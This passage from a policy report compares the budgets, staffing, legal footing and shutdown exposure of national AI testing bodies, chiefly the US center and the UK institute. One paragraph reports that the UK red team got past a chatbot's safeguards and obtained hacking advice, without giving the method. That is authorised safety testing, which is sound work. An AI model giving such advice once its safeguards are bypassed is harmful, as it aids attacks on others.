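All of these except India's were taking part in the international network of testing bodies in July 2026, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The network dropped "safety" from its own name in February 2026 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to another briefing by the institute.

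### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch. The Commission created it by its own decision on January 24, 2024, according to the OECD, and gave it broad responsibilities, including speaking for the EU in international discussions of AI. The office is a regulator, unlike the US center and the UK institute.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU office has been able to demand information and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office could therefore demand the kind of access that the UK institute lost for 17 days in 2026, although a developer under pressure from its own government might still refuse.

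The EU budget funds the office. The EU sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027, and the European Parliament and the member governments agree on each year's budget within those ceilings. The Commission then divides its staff among its departments.

Staff numbers give a good idea of the AI Office's priority within the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit's headcount is a better comparison with the UK institute, because the office also promotes the use of AI and carries out other parts of the EU's AI Act. As enforcement began, the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

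Hiring, as well as money, limits the EU AI Office's growth. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes a slow process in which every recruit must be an EU citizen and the Commission feels pressure to balance 27 nationalities.

The Commission could probably reorganize the AI Office or move its specialists to other subjects without a new law. But the AI Act would still require the Commission to supervise the most powerful models, and the Commission could be sued for failing to act if it neglected that duty.

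Changing the duty itself takes legislation, and EU lawmakers have already amended the act once. Their Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems and, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, expanded the office's enforcement powers from July 27, 2026. A later amendment could remove those powers.

New European commissioners took office in December 2024, less than a year after the EU AI Office was created. The office kept its role under them and has since gained powers and staff.

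### Canada's institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of the federal innovation department. Its abbreviation, CAISI, is also used by the US center under its second name, so a budget figure for "CAISI" could refer to either country.

Canada's government set aside C$50 million for its AI safety institute in the April 2024 budget, The Logic reported. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes this as an initial budget for five years. That averages C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, which is less than the US center gets.

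CIFAR, a research charity that has helped run Canada's AI strategy since 2017, received C$27 million from the government to run the institute's research grant program. If that money came out of the C$50 million, as seems likely, the government kept C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for everything else.

CIFAR holds its money under an agreement with the government, so a minister would have to reopen or end that agreement to take the money back. The department's part of the institute, which is closer to testing, depends on the minister and on the spending that Parliament approves each year. According to The Logic, the institute's mandate included testing models, but officials were still deciding which risks to check for and whether to test before release. A minister could therefore reduce the government's own testing without cutting the grants to researchers, and the institute would still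 look active from outside.

CIFAR's program awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). That is less than half of the C$5.4 million it would spend each year if CIFAR spread the money evenly over five years. New grant programs often start slowly, but money not yet promised to researchers is easy to cut.

Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as Canada's prime minister in March 2025. The new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, kept Canada's AI safety institute and praised its work with the UK institute in a July 2025 announcement (Government of Canada, 2025). The Canadian institute put C$1 million into its British counterpart's grant program through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

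The government committed more money in June 2026, when its delayed AI strategy included C$2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*). The safety institute and three much older research centers, Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute, together received commitments of over C$200 million (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*), but that total doesn't show the safety institute's share. In October, Solomon renewed the partnership with Britain during a visit to London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*).

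The institute has therefore survived a new prime minister and a new minister. But Carney and Trudeau both led the Liberal Party, so the institute has not yet been through a change of governing party.

Australia also put its institute in a government department. In May 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney called for up to A$100 million a year for the institute in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (QOSHE, 2026). She argued, in part, that the money would help Australia lead a fast-growing industry. That economic argument may persuade a treasurer, but it also gives the government a reason to cut the funding if the industry doesn't grow.

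### Japan's institute, inside a technical agency

The secretariat of Japan's institute is part of IPA, a technical agency that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office plan for strengthening the institute, lists 31 staff, some shared with other organizations, and ¥380 million from the fiscal year 2024 supplementary budget. The 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much. At the plan's exchange rate of ¥150 to the dollar, that is about $59 million, more than five times NIST's figure for the US center.

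The new money came with ambitious staffing targets. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. The Cabinet Office's slower roadmap sets targets of 60 people in the fiscal year that began in April 2026 and 100 by fiscal year 2028. To reach 60 sooner, the government asked other ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years.

A supplementary budget, which Japan's parliament passes partway through the year, can bring the institute a large sum quickly. But it doesn't guarantee the same amount the next year, when the institute will still have to pay any staff it hired. The ordinary budget for fiscal year 2026 gave the institute little to rely on. In *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of that year's AI budget, the Cabinet Office counted ¥502.7 billion for AI but only ¥1.1 billion for governing it, and listed no item under the institute's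 name.

The government had considered a regular budget item. The earlier *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* summarized the ministries' requests and included new money, apparently ¥680 million, for the institute and its partners to work on the security of AI agents. The item may have been dropped from the later summary because the supplementary budget paid for similar work. If so, the institute received far more money than the ministries had requested, but that funding was less secure.

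Funding can also pass through several agencies. A diagram from Japan's Cabinet Office shows the money for one program on AI agents and benchmarks going from that office to the economy ministry, then to IPA as an operating grant, and then to contractors. Because an operating grant is a general contribution to an agency's costs, IPA's managers have some say in how to use it. They could protect the institute from a small cut with money from other parts of the agency, or use the institute's share to cover a shortage elsewhere.

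Takaichi's party has proposed that the Cabinet Office share responsibility for the institute and, together with the economy ministry, pay it a stable operating grant. According to the strengthening plan, sharing responsibility would require a change in the law. The institute's July 2026 presentation still places its secretariat under only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

A wider budget reform might help sooner. Takaichi wants to end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026), so ministries are moving such spending into their ordinary requests. In *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), the Cabinet Office asked for ¥100.9 billion for a new program to spread specialized AI through the economy. The program includes safety and risk evaluation of advanced AI, but its description does not mention the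 institute. A sum named for the institute in the final 2027 budget would be better evidence of its future, because the program's evaluation money could go to others.

The institute began under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, and Takaichi is the third prime minister to oversee it. All three came from the Liberal Democratic Party, and the institute grew most under Takaichi. Akiko Murakami, its first executive director, was still in the post in July 2026.

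### Research institutes and universities

South Korea made its institute an affiliate of ETRI, a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Early on, it had eight people, all on loan from ETRI, and planned to grow to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Borrowing staff let the institute open quickly, but it also meant that ETRI could weaken it by recalling those staff, without any visible change in the institute's budget.

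South Korea also wrote its AI safety institute into law. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, calls for the science minister to set up or run one, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The institute had opened a month before the act passed.

The country then went through a sharper political change than Canada or Japan. In June 2025, Lee Jae-myung of the then main opposition party won the presidency. The version of the act that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) promulgated in January 2026 still has a separate article on the institute. This is better evidence of durability than the Canadian or Japanese record, although the opposition held a majority in the assembly when the law passed, so the new governing party had little reason to abandon it.

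A legal provision that names an institute works much like an American authorization, since the money still has to come through a budget. South Korea's total AI budget nearly tripled to 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The government's priorities included a national computing center and 260,000 advanced chips, so the institute's funding could have stayed flat while the total rose.

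In May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research center at Nanyang Technological University, as its national AI safety institute. The center's staff work for the university, which makes it harder for a minister to dismiss a director or order a researcher to drop a finding. But a center that depends on government grants can lose them when an agreement ends, and the government can name another organization as the national institute. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no change of governing party has tested this arrangement.

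### Networks of existing bodies

France's INESIA links several public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without forming a separate legal entity. India's institute also works through partner institutions. When each partner pays for its own share of the work, a minister has no single budget to cut. But any partner can drop the work when its own budget shrinks, without anyone having to announce a cut to AI testing.

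Japan has some experience of this weakness, because its institute depends on IPA and on a network of twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organizations. In the April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office concluded that the institute had failed to become a command center for the national research institutes and was only using what they produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese language models safer, and the safety institute supplied it to other countries under its own name.

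The Cabinet Office also found that the institute could not yet build its own testing tools or evaluate models itself because it lacked staff and money. The institute had mainly published guides for companies. Its partners' work made it look better equipped than it was, and the partners could redirect that work whenever their priorities changed.

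## What the money buys in staff and testing

How much a testing body can learn about a model in the time a developer allows depends on its technical staff, their computing resources and security clearances, and how much access developers give them to their models. A budget doesn't show this, but outsiders can also look at which models the body tested, how long the tests took, and which faults developers acknowledge. The UK institute looks stronger than the US center on most of these measures, but only some of the difference comes from money.

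### Why the published funding ratios differ

In November 2026 the Associated Press, in an article for ABC News, described the US center's $10 million a year as "about one-eighth" of the British budget. A few months earlier, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had put the UK institute's funding at "almost six times" the center's. Both ratios are arithmetically correct, but they are based on different measures of funding.

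The Associated Press counts only the center's annual appropriation. Transformer adds half of the $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which brings the American figure to about $15 million. Neither article gives its British figure in pounds, but both can be estimated from the exchange rate. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) converts £360 million to about $480 million and £145,000 to about $195,000, so a pound was worth $1.33 to $1.35. At $1.34, the £60 million planned for 2026–27 is about $80 million, eight times the $10 million appropriation. The previous year's £66 million is about $88 million, 5.9 times Transformer's $15 million. Transformer probably used the older sum, which the AI Security Institute has kept on its website.

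The table shows how many times larger the British budget is under each combination. It includes NIST's own base of $11 million for the center, with and without $5 million from the loan.

| US center's budget | Against £60 million | Against £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| $11 million | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| $15 million | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| $16 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The right row depends on the date. The think tank IFP spreads the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so when the Associated Press article appeared, the center could rely on that money only if some was still unspent. For mid-2026, the best comparison is £60 million against $15 million or $16 million, a ratio of a little over five after currency conversion.

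The New York Times article mentions the £360 million behind the UK institute alongside the roughly $10 million that the US center would receive "this year". The British sum must cover several years, so dividing one by the other would misleadingly make the UK institute look 48 times richer.

### How many people do the work

Headcounts for the UK's AI Security Institute are hard to compare without a date and a description of who is counted. The institute's website lists "100+ technical staff", in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while Japan's government aimed for 200 people on the British model. Perhaps 200 covers everyone and 100 covers only scientists and engineers. Old figures also stay online, and one passage on the institute's website gives "over 30 technical staff" beside news from February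 2026.

Published staff figures for the US center are hard to find, but its size can be estimated from its budget. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee and a full cost of about $350,000. IFP's allowances for other overheads, contracts and computing bring the cost to about $450,000 per person, so $15 million would support about 33 people and $10 million about 22. NIST's 2027 request of $16 million for 34 new posts implies a similar cost of about $470,000 each. The estimate also fits Transformer's statement that the UK institute has more than three times the center's staff.

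If the institute has about 100 people in all, it has far more money per person than the center. Some of that money goes to computing and to grants for outside researchers. If it has 200 people, it spends about $400,000 per person, roughly the same as the center, and the staffing gap is about as large as the funding gap.

The center's staff also do work other than testing models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed the center's focus areas, which included supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy and tracking competition with China. Although the team has only about 30 people, Transformer reports that they are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. In a team this small, however, one resignation can end a whole line of testing.

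### The dismissals of 2025 and later departures

In February 2025, NIST prepared to dismiss its probationary employees, mostly recent hires, whom a federal agency can remove with much less procedure than permanent staff. Axios' *Scoop* put the planned cut at 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and described the US center as "gutted". The center was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably still on probation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar total but reported that officials had not decided how many people would go, although some had received verbal notice.

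On March 3 the Commerce Department dismissed only 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15 percent of the number planned. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that support the American chip industry, and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same totals and reports that the dismissals came after a federal court in California ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order such firings at other agencies.

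Neither report says how many of the 73 worked at the center. If Axios is right that no technical staff lost their jobs, the center's testers kept theirs in this round, and "gutted" describes a plan that officials mostly did not carry out. The threat of dismissal could still have led some testers to leave, because people with their skills can easily find work at a company.

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three people would be about a tenth of a staff of 33, though the Associated Press mentions later departures without counting them. How much testing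 the center would lose depends on whether the three kept supervising it from the White House.

### Pay and hiring rules

Both governments had to make exceptions to their ordinary rules to hire people whom AI companies also want. The table compares the terms in recent job advertisements.

| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical salaries | $120,579 to $195,200 | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $194,000) |
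| Pay system | NIST's own performance-based system | Base salary plus a technical allowance |
| Nationality | US citizens only | Any nationality possible |
| Vetting | Federal suitability check, drug test, financial disclosure | Criminal record check and basic clearance, with higher clearance for some posts |

The salary range for the US center comes from a December 2025 NIST advertisement, *Apply on USAJobs*. The top salaries at the US center and the UK institute are almost identical at current exchange rates. Companies offer far more, and The New York Times reports that many of the UK institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. IFP argues that the US center would need special pay authorities to hire senior researchers and team leaders at salaries above the present ceiling.

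According to a notice for another technical post at the center, NIST can speed up hiring through direct-hire authority because it has a severe shortage of candidates. This authority lets managers choose among qualified applicants without ranking them or giving preference to military veterans. But the appointment is temporary and can be extended for up to four years before a new competition. New employees may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment ends unless NIST certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". NIST can consider the agency's or the government's goals when deciding.

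This certification greatly increases new staff's exposure to politics. In March 2025 officials had to act to dismiss probationary employees, but under the notice an official could remove a tester just by not signing a certificate. The notice does not specify who signs, so an assessor should ask whether the decision belongs to the center's director, to NIST or to someone higher in the Commerce Department.

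Britain has a special arrangement for pay. The AI Security Institute's advertisement *Misuse Red Team* lists a top salary of £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance. The post is outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital staff, and the government makes employer pension contributions only on the base pay. If ministers or the Treasury stopped offering the allowance to new recruits, the institute would soon struggle to replace people who left, even if its total budget stayed the same.

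The nationality rules involve a trade-off between a wider hiring pool and easier access to secret work. Britain can recruit more widely, and an American, Xander Davies, leads its red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses). But British clearance rules can keep experts who haven't lived in the country for long out of classified discussions, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The US center excludes foreign researchers from these posts, but its recruits should be easier to clear for secret work.

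### Computing and access to models

The UK institute advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, but that figure is the value of a national program that other researchers also use. Under IFP's formula, the US center would spend only about $1 million of a $15 million budget on computing, though this is a planning estimate rather than its actual spending.

Access matters at least as much. In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. Accounts differ on how much developers tell the institute about how they build their models. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained. Both accounts could be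 true if companies share their safety methods but keep their training data and techniques secret. An assessor can gauge access to a given model by asking whether the testers received a version with reduced safeguards, how many days they had it, and what they could see besides its answers.

### What each body has tested

By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST. That is about two a month since its first testing agreements in August 2024, a high rate for a team of about 30. But NIST didn't define "evaluation" in its announcement, and the term can mean a week's work on one narrow danger or months of work on several. Some of the 40 may also be repeat tests of the same model.

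The public can examine only some of this work. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Anyone can download these models, so the center needed no company's permission to test them. The list also includes joint tests with the UK institute. It understates the center's work on unreleased American models, especially because the center stopped publishing some reports in 2026.

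The UK institute has published more about the leading American models. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, although its testers may have started earlier. In the same months it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. That speed shows that the testers are skilled, but the safeguards may also have been weak.

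The network attack result casts doubt on part of IFP's costing. IFP assumes that many tests can "run for many years" before they need major changes, so a body could hire engineers to build them and later move those engineers to other work. But once models can complete a test, it is less useful for measuring stronger models, and a harder one is needed. If that happens often, the body needs its engineers permanently, and a temporary loan is a poor way to pay them.

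### Faults that developers acknowledge

AI companies publish a system card for each major model, describing the model's abilities, risks and testing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US center found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the UK institute finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss.

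The British half of the claim is plausible. Davies told The New York Times that companies try to fix what the red team reports and then report the results back. A developer has little reason to credit an outsider with finding a fault that doesn't exist, so such acknowledgments are better evidence of useful work than a testing body's own count of evaluations.

The missing American findings are weaker evidence. The center may have found nothing new, but it may also have reported faults privately, found the same ones as the British testers, or worked on subjects the company could not discuss publicly. NIST describes its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", which suggests the center shares its findings with companies. The comparison also stops in mid-2026.

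A repeat of this check on newer cards would need to search for all of the center's names and record separately whether the center tested the model and whether the card credits it with finding a specific fault. If a card mentions a test but no fault, the safeguards may have held.

### How much of the difference comes from money

The simplest explanation for the UK institute's stronger public record is that it has several times the money and staff. IFP's costing supports this. IFP estimates that basic evaluations of the main dangers would cost $26 million a year, and that the center would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks. These estimates are part of IFP's case for Congress to raise the center's budget, but IFP consulted evaluation organizations and compared its figures with British staffing.

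Secrecy could make the gap look larger than it is. The center can also test in classified settings, and NIST has tasked it with coordinating with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. But the UK institute also keeps much of its research private, so secrecy would explain the gap only if the US center withholds a larger share.

Other agencies also do work that doesn't appear in the center's budget. Their experts advise it through a joint task force on AI and national security, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside specialists to join as guest researchers. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) notes that a presidential order of June 2026 gave tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If those tasks include testing, comparing the center with the UK institute understates what the American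 government can do. But other agencies can withdraw their help when they need their people back, and the center's director can't order those people to stay.

More money also doesn't quickly lead to more testers. In the year to March 2025, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a unit in the same British department as the institute, spent only £5 million of its £12 million, mainly because hiring was slow. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025) takes those figures from the Financial Times. NIST also committed only about three-quarters of its AI money in 2025. An assessor should ask how many posts a body has filled, as well as how many it can afford.

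Developers' choices about access may matter more than budget or staffing. The UK institute's larger budget did not help during the 17 days when it could not get new American models. The fairest comparison of the two bodies would use a model that both tested with the same access and for the same number of days. Their joint tests come closest, but a joint report may not show which body found what.

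If Congress grants the president's request for 2027, the center could roughly double its staff and test more. But for the first year, about half of its staff could be in a trial period and would need an official's signature to keep their jobs.

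## Working through stopgap funding and shutdowns

The US center cannot begin that expansion yet because Congress has not passed a full-year appropriation for fiscal year 2027. Since October 1 the center has depended on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at last year's rate. If it expires without a replacement, funding lapses and most of NIST has to stop work. Both stopgap funding and a lapse can happen even if no one in Washington objects to the center.

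### What a continuing resolution allows

President Trump signed the current stopgap on September 2, 2026, and it runs through December 11, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The text in the Congressional Record (2026) funds work that agencies were already doing in 2026, at the rate set in the 2026 acts. Agencies may not use the money to start or resume anything that had no funding that year, and they must take only "the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* explains that stopgaps usually contain limits like these so that Congress can still decide full-year funding later.

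Congress can write exceptions for named programs into a stopgap bill, which budget staff call anomalies. The current stopgap has them for the 2030 census, the launch schedule of a satellite system and the FBI's preparations for the 2028 Olympics. Another lets the Treasury start work on hosting a G7 finance summit, as the president's 2027 budget proposed. The stopgap has none for NIST. A one-sentence anomaly could have let the center start growing in October, but someone has to request an anomaly and Congress has to agree to it.

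The law also lets an agency spend faster on salaries if it would otherwise have to furlough staff (send them home without pay). The agency must first cut or postpone its other administrative costs, so it is likely to cut travel before it furloughs anyone.

The White House budget office releases money to agencies in portions, and OpenOMB, a website that collects the office's approvals, lists them for NIST account by account. The office approved NIST's research account for fiscal year 2025 on September 28, 2024, three days before the year began. Because the center has no account of its own, outsiders can't tell from these approvals how much money it receives.

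The stopgap also does not set the center's share. It copies the 2026 act, which has no line item for the center, so the Commerce Department could give the center less, as it could in an ordinary year.

### Seventy-two days of money

The period from October 1 to December 11 is 72 days, just under a fifth of the year. The table shows what the center would have at three annual rates: the $10 million that Congress mentioned, NIST's own base of $11 million, and the $28 million requested for 2027. The last column assumes that Congress extends the stopgap to March 31.

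| Annual rate | 72 days, to December 11 | 182 days, to March 31 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.0 million | $5.0 million |
| $11 million | $2.2 million | $5.5 million |
| $28 million | $5.5 million | $14.0 million |

By December 11 the center will have had about $3.5 million less than it would have had under the request. By the end of March the difference would be about $9 million.

The low rate probably holds the center back more than the ban on new activities. The center already tests models for cyber and biological dangers, so it is allowed to continue, and it can replace people who leave. But most of the 34 new posts in the request have to wait because there is no money for them. Any kind of work the center did not do in 2026 would need an exception. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, the ban covers programs and activities without funding and authority in the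 2026 acts, so government lawyers must decide whether a new type of test is a new activity or part of an existing one.

A late increase is also hard to spend well. Suppose Congress funds the center at an annual rate of $10 million until March 31 and then provides $28 million for the full year. The center would have about $23 million left for the remaining six months, so it would have to spend at more than four times its earlier rate. It could not recruit 34 specialists on April 1, so it would have to put much of the money into contracts and computing, or carry it into the next year if the final act allowed that.

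The final sum could also be lower than the stopgap rate, and whatever the center had already spent would count against it, so careful managers hold money back. After Congress passed a stopgap in November 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill* described how agencies facing possible cuts had to plan for the lower figure while inflation reduced the value of the money they had.

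### A whole year on a stopgap

In March 2025, after passing shorter stopgaps, Congress passed a full-year one for fiscal year 2025 that gave NIST's laboratories the same sum as in 2024. NIST's construction account also stayed at $87.8 million, excluding projects chosen by members of Congress (NIST, 2026).

A stopgap that repeats last year's funding also repeats last year's cuts. Congress had reduced NIST's budget by more than 10 percent in 2024. In a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025), the signers complained that the stopgap had extended this cut for another year and made NIST's work on AI harder. The center was in its second year and might have been expected to grow, but Congress had still suggested no more than $10 million for it.

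The long wait for a final budget may also help explain why NIST committed only about three-quarters of its AI money that year. The change of administration and the dismissals of March 2025 may have contributed too, and the totals don't show how much each factor mattered.

### Who works during a funding lapse

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal agencies from spending or promising money that Congress has not provided, and from accepting unpaid work except in emergencies. An agency without an appropriation therefore has to close most of its operations, even when everyone expects Congress to provide the money later. In a furlough letter dated October 30, 2025, the Commerce Department (2025) told staff that it could make no new financial commitments except to shut down in an orderly way or to carry out "excepted" work.

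Work is excepted only if there is a reasonable likelihood that delaying it would significantly endanger human life or property, according to the Commerce Department's plan for an earlier lapse that Congress narrowly avoided (Commerce Department, 2023). The department expected most of its offices to finish closing down within four hours.

Weather forecasters meet this test easily. Routine evaluation of an unreleased AI model probably doesn't, because the danger is uncertain and the developer can still delay the release. Officials would have a better case for keeping a few testers at work if criminals were already using a released model to attack hospitals. Officials have considerable discretion in applying the test, and they decide whether the center stays partly open.

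Excepted employees work without pay until the funding lapse ends. *Science Agencies Grappling with Shutdown Aftermath* (Ambrose, 2019) reported that Congress guaranteed back pay to civil servants in the 2018–19 shutdown, but not to contractors. Contractors could generally keep working, with pay, if the agency had funded their work in advance and they didn't need its buildings or managers. A testing body that had paid an outside evaluator in advance might keep one project going this way.

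Leftover money can do more, because it pays the agency's own staff. The Department of Energy (2025) plans to run on balances from earlier years and furlough staff only when these run out. Its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had furloughed nobody by the tenth day of the 2025 shutdown, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA to use essential—but unpaid—workers to keep weapons stockpile safe* (2025). But the money ran out before the shutdown ended, and the agency furloughed staff for the first time in its history, Zhang (2025) reported in *Science Agencies Face Backlogs Following Record-long Shutdown*.

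### The shutdown of October and November 2025

That shutdown lasted 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, the longest the country had seen. NIST planned to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees, or 34.5 percent, at work (Friedman, 2025, *Shutdown plans*). The Commerce Department overall planned to keep about 19 percent, based on figures in Bloomberg Tax's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025). NIST's share was probably higher because it could pay for semiconductor research from the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, whose funding does not depend on the annual budget. *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* (Zhang, 2025) mentions this exception.

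Under the Commerce Department's plan for a lapse in funding, most research at NIST would stop, but "certain activities" of the US center with funding from outside annual appropriations "may continue", according to the passage quoted in Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025). The passage doesn't specify the activities or the source of the money. One likely source is the award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was separate from NIST's appropriation. The center was therefore allowed to continue some of its work, but this is weak evidence that its testers kept working.

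NIST's face and iris recognition tests are the closest parallel to the center's work, and it is clearer what happened to them during the shutdown. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST measures how accurate they are. Throughout the shutdown, NIST suspended three of these programs, processed no submissions and answered no inquiries, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. Some companies time product launches around the results. They could still submit the same algorithm in November and get the same measurement late, but an AI developer may have launched its model by then.

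The administration also used the lapse to try to cut staff permanently. Shortly before it began, OMB (2025), the White House budget office, told agencies to consider layoffs in programs that had no other source of money and were "not consistent with the President's priorities". After Congress restored funding, agencies were to keep only the minimum staff needed for duties set in statute. No statute required the center to exist, so it could have lost all its staff. The center was probably safe in 2025, because it had some outside funding and a role in the president's AI plans. A testing body that had just embarrassed the White House might have been less safe.

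The layoffs that followed do not appear, from the published evidence, to have reached the center. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported about 600 layoffs across the Commerce Department by the budget office's count, or about 440 by a department official's. Fewer than 40 were at NIST, in a program that helps small manufacturers. Courts blocked layoff notices at several agencies, and the law that ended the shutdown canceled all notices issued since October 1 and barred new ones through January, according to Zhang.

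### The lapses of 2026 and the December deadline

NIST got its full-year funding for 2026 on January 23, after 43 days of shutdown and 72 days on a stopgap. The timing was lucky, because the government had two more funding lapses that winter and spring, described in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The first began at the end of January, because Congress had not passed six of its spending bills, and ended on February 3. The second affected only the Department of Homeland Security and lasted from February 14 to April 30.

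Neither lapse affected NIST's annual appropriation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026) also reports that the science agencies' act was signed a week before the Senate passed the package for most other agencies. The lapses could still have affected the center through its partners. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which later wrote guidance with NIST, is part of the Department of Homeland Security and went 76 days without its regular funding.

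NIST has no such protection now, because the 2026 act covered spending only until September 30. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that Congress still had no agreed plan on December 7, four days before the deadline. Senate leaders were preparing a large package that would fund the government into early 2027 and include the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and other measures. House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Both approaches depended on a compromise over money for military action against Iran.

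If Congress passes nothing in time, funding will lapse on Saturday, December 12, and this lapse will include NIST. The center may be less prepared than in 2025 because it may have little or no Technology Modernization Fund money left.

Another stopgap is more likely, since most lawmakers want to avoid a shutdown. According to Trapnell, the administration has reportedly suggested March 31 as the new end date, while some Democrats prefer February. A stopgap to either date would keep the center's funding at last year's rate for about five or six months of the fiscal year, unless Congress adds an anomaly for it.

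### How long the damage lasts

Most of the evidence on the after-effects of shutdowns comes from agency officials and scientists speaking soon afterward. They have an interest in steadier budgets, and few of them quantify the losses. But they agree that an agency's recovery takes longer than the shutdown itself.

The 2018–19 shutdown lasted 35 days, and NIST furloughed about 90 percent of its staff. Carl Williams, then acting head of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, said that laboratories with sophisticated equipment such as clean rooms take a long time to restart. The shutdown also delayed a consortium that NIST was setting up with the quantum technology industry. NIST expected the closure of its neutron research facility, which hundreds of outside scientists use, to complicate work there for at least six months. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, called the effect "not a one-for-one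 delay" and acknowledged that some employees had left because of the shutdown, though not in large numbers.

After the 2025 shutdown, the acting director of the National Science Foundation told staff that the agency could not recover the lost time and would not carry out everything it had planned for the year. The shutdown also delayed publication. Luke Oeding, a researcher at Auburn University, told Zhang that a research team could not release its articles because the Air Force laboratory funding the work had to review them first. A testing body whose reports need clearance from another agency could face the same delay, even if its own staff were working.

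AI testers should be able to resume work faster than physicists because they have no clean rooms to restart, but losing people would hurt them more. Tony Beasley, who ran the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, warned in 2019 that if specialized staff took other jobs during a long shutdown, rebuilding the team would take years. The US center's small team faces the same risk.

### Furloughs and launch dates

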